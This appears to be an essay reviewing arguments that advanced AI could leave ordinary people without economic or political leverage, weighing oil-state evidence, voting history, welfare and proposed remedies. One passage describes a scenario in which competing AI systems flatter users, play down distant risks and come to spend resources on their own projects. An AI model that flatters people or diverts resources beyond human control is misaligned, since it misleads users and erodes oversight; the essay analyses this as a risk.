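Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on the motives of those in power. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that did all the work would remove the first motive, and surveillance and autonomous drones could weaken the second.

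Drago and Laine compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries, and have to prepare for the oil running out.

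Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and his colleagues, do not assume that AI will want power. They expect people to remain in charge, at least for a while, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which even the rich and powerful lose control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, finds that last step unconvincing. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do, governments can tax them heavily. Competition between easily copied AI workers might also push their wages down to the cost of running them. The notes estimate that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

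This is a good objection to the idea that everyone would lose out, but it is little reassurance to people who own no capital, since they would depend on others' generosity either way.

### The record of oil states

If rulers provide for people because they need them, states that get their money from natural resources should treat their citizens worse. Drago and Laine's starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has unmined minerals worth more than $24 trillion, and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example can't show what resource income does by itself, because unmined minerals bring in no income and the country has been through long wars.

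Researchers comparing many countries have long disagreed about whether reliance on natural resources leads to authoritarian rule. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. They think this changed because governments took control of the oil industry in the 1970s. One estimate they cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the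 early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

That timing supports Drago and Laine, since the harm appears once the money reaches the state. But the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also cite studies finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies.

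Norway fits that pattern. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the world's healthiest and best educated. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it, especially quickly.

Dictatorships also vary widely in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

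Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided welfare because they feared an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and used it to draw away the movement's supporters. In a worldwide comparison, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because welfare does not satisfy people who want their own country.

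Oman's rulers, then, had a reason to provide for people even without needing most people's labour. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler collects $10 billion a year and has a 30% chance of losing it all to a revolt. Spending $2 billion on schools and clinics cuts that chance to 5%. He then keeps $7.6 billion on average, compared with $7 billion if he spends nothing, so the spending leaves him better off. But if AI surveillance cut the chance of revolt to 5% at little cost, he could keep about $9.5 billion on average without funding schools or clinics. Drago and Laine expect AI to help rulers in this way, so they think the threat of revolt will protect people less than it did in Oman.

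### Strikes, wars and the vote

The history of voting rights also gives some support to the idea that being needed gives people power. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament into giving every man over 25 a vote, though wealthier and better-educated men received extra votes. But a general strike against the extra votes failed in 1902, and the system lasted until after the First World War.

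War service has an equally mixed record of winning people the vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, which left out most of the young women who had made shells for the war. French women did similar work but could not vote until 1944. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. Paying tax does not guarantee representation either. People in Washington, D.C. pay federal income tax but have no voting member of Congress.

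These cases suggest that being useful helped people who were already organising, but was often not enough. Eibl and Hertog cite research finding that threats from the left led European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War. But such threats depend partly on elites needing people. A strike works because an employer can't produce without the strikers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if soldiers refuse to shoot.

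Drago and Laine find a similar pattern in much older history. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate a battlefield. Iron later let states arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Robot soldiers could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

### People who are supported without working

Rich countries spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners, which shows that people can be provided for when their work is not needed. But pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and younger voters expect to grow old. Workers also pay much of the cost. A society in which nobody worked would still have voters, but no workers whose taxes the state relied on.

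People whose disabilities have always kept them out of work are a better test, since the state has never gained from their labour and does not expect to. Many governments support them, though often meagrely. Economic need does not easily explain this support, which suggests that sympathy and a sense of shared membership are part of the reason.

The Gulf states fit the theory even less well. In Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners do most of the work but have few political rights, while citizens get free healthcare and often well-paid government jobs. The people the economy needs most are treated worse. How well people are treated there depends more on citizenship than on usefulness, and automation would not by itself take away anyone's citizenship.

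### Whether votes and habits would hold

People will not all lose their jobs at once, so voters could secure an income while the economy still depends on them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI, and suggests directing support to those who lose their jobs. Voters might also slow automation, whereas scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume that technological progress continues without interruption, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

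Duvenaud thinks voters will keep electing candidates who promise to put people first, and that those candidates will keep failing to do so, because a country that held back its AI would fall behind its rivals. He says nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Drago and Laine argue that taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income would also make a country fall behind.

Competition between countries limits a government's ability to restrict military AI or ban automation. It is a weaker argument against supporting people once output has grown a hundredfold, because a 2.6% tax on spending could then pay everyone $20,000 a year. A tax that small would be very unlikely to make a country lose an arms race. The difficult years would come earlier, when many people had lost their wages but output had not yet grown much.

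Laws and customs can also survive long after the conditions that produced them. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because cutting them gives a government's opponents a cause to rally around. Duvenaud's counterexamples are the English aristocracy, who owned land and had connections but missed out on most of the new industrial wealth, and kings who became figureheads.

Kings are an odd example to worry about, though, because several royal families still live in palaces at public expense, long after their countries stopped needing them to govern. Others lost everything, but in revolutions rather than gradually. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small share of the machines' output forever, but he worries that they would be very vulnerable.

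### If support becomes cheap

Growth would make it easier for a ruler to provide for people. Spending $2 billion a year on schools and clinics would take 20% of a ruler's revenue if it were $10 billion, but only 0.2% if it grew to $1 trillion. At the higher revenue, the spending would be worthwhile to the ruler if it lowered the chance of revolt by about a fifth of a percentage point. Even if it brought no return, a ruler would need very little kindness to provide it.

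Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people comfortable despite great inequality, but they doubt this would last. They argue that greed and rivalry between states have no natural stopping point, and that tensions have risen recently even though the world is richer than ever. This is a fair warning about an arrangement in which people have no power, but it does not show that a rich elite would bother to withdraw support that costs them so little.

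AI might also help people keep what they have. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. Leaders could ask truthful, highly capable AI advisers whether their plans would end in disaster. Since only a few states and companies lead in AI, their leaders might agree on limits. The process would also be slow enough for people to notice problems and respond.

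But an obedient AI serves whoever gives it orders. If only the owners of the machines have capable, loyal systems, those systems will help them keep their wealth. The same notes describe how things could go wrong even if many people had AI. In this scenario, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People gradually come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects. Those who object keep investing carefully, but they are a shrinking minority. This is possible, but it would require a great many people to ignore good advice for a long time.

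### Who would look after the air and the farmland

People need many things that machines don't. Owners of machines would maintain power lines, data cables and freight roads for their own use. Chip factories need extremely clean air and water, but they purify their own. Only people would use sewers, hospitals, houses and farms. Drago and Laine describe oil states that similarly build only what they need to get the oil to port. They add that parents may still want human teachers, but that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

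Shared services could become expensive before they disappeared. Suppose a town's waterworks costs $10 million a year. A data centre pays $6 million of that for cooling water, and 50,000 residents pay $80 each. If the data centre switches to a sealed cooling system, each resident has to pay $200 for the same service. Someone with an income of $20,000 a year could afford that. A secure income would therefore solve much of the problem, because companies will sell water, food and housing to anyone who can pay.

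Nobody can buy clean air just for themselves. Suppose a filter costs a power plant $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm to people and $500,000 of corrosion to machines. The owner would not install it just to protect the machines. A government might require it, but if officials counted only lost output as harm, the filter would no longer be worth its cost once people stopped working, because only the corrosion would still count. To justify the filter then, the law would have to value health itself, as many environmental rules already do.

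People would compete directly with machines for farmland. Duvenaud expects people to live well for a long time, perhaps in what he calls luxury apartments, until the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or power runs short. Others might then see a family's acre as "criminally decadent", since the same energy could run millions of simulated minds.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how strong such pressures would be. For food, a rough estimate is possible from the earlier figure of $2.40 per person a day. Using land to feed 8.2 billion people means giving up about $7 trillion worth of electricity a year, or nearly 6% of present world output. In an economy a hundred times larger, the same electricity would be worth less than 0.1% of output if its price stayed the same. If the value of land grew as fast as the economy, the share would still be nearly 6%, which is enough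 to tempt someone to use the land for electricity instead. Laws that reserve farmland for food would therefore be easiest to pass while the land is still cheap.

### Keeping some bargaining power

Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for longer. They propose developing AI that works alongside people, such as better interfaces, augmented-reality displays and models that a small business can adapt to its local knowledge. Their precedent is the personal computer, which gave computing power to people outside large organisations.

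Drago and Laine also want governments to fund defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped get Covid vaccines into use quickly. Without such defences, a disaster could lead governments to put all advanced AI under a single authority. Drago and Laine oppose that because whoever ran the authority would control most of the economy and have little need of anyone else.

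Drago and Laine's plan depends on having enough time. In April 2025 they cited trends implying that it would take almost seven years for AI to do month-long software tasks reliably. Redwood Research has since reported that AI can often do massive software tasks if the results are easy to check, so the wait looks likely to be shorter in programming. Drago and Laine also accept that people will eventually be of little economic use. They hope ownership of AI will be widely spread by then, so people's security would again depend on property and law.

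Promises by AI companies are a weak substitute. OpenAI adopted a structure meant to distribute its profits above a certain level to the world. By April 2025, according to Drago and Laine, it was changing that structure to remove limits on the profits it could keep.

Workers might bargain with their employers instead, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that this can't fully correct excessive automation. When a company lays people off, those workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. If *N* similar companies share the market, each ignores a fraction 1 − 1/*N* of the damage, which is half with two companies and 99% with a hundred. A union can make its own employer take account of its members' losses, but not of other companies' lost sales. An agreement among all the companies could do that, but each would gain by staying out of it, so the remaining option is a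 tax or a rule imposed by government.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, and recommends competition policy and changes to those institutions. More competitors would make it harder for one company to dominate a country's politics, but in the layoff model they would also make automation more excessive.

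Other proposals try to give people power that does not depend on their work. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to Drago and Laine, recommends citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. Lobbyists would struggle to cultivate members in advance, but an assembly has power only if officials carry out its decisions. Duvenaud wants better forecasting and better ways for governments to coordinate, and he wants both in place before leaders conclude that they have nothing to gain by listening to people.

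A public wealth fund that pays its returns to the treasury gives the government an income that does not depend on its citizens, much as oil does. A fund that pays citizens directly leaves less for officials to withhold. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that direct payments to people were the most effective way of sharing oil wealth to prevent conflict. They also found that handing over a large share of the wealth could prevent violence, while handing over a small share could set it off.
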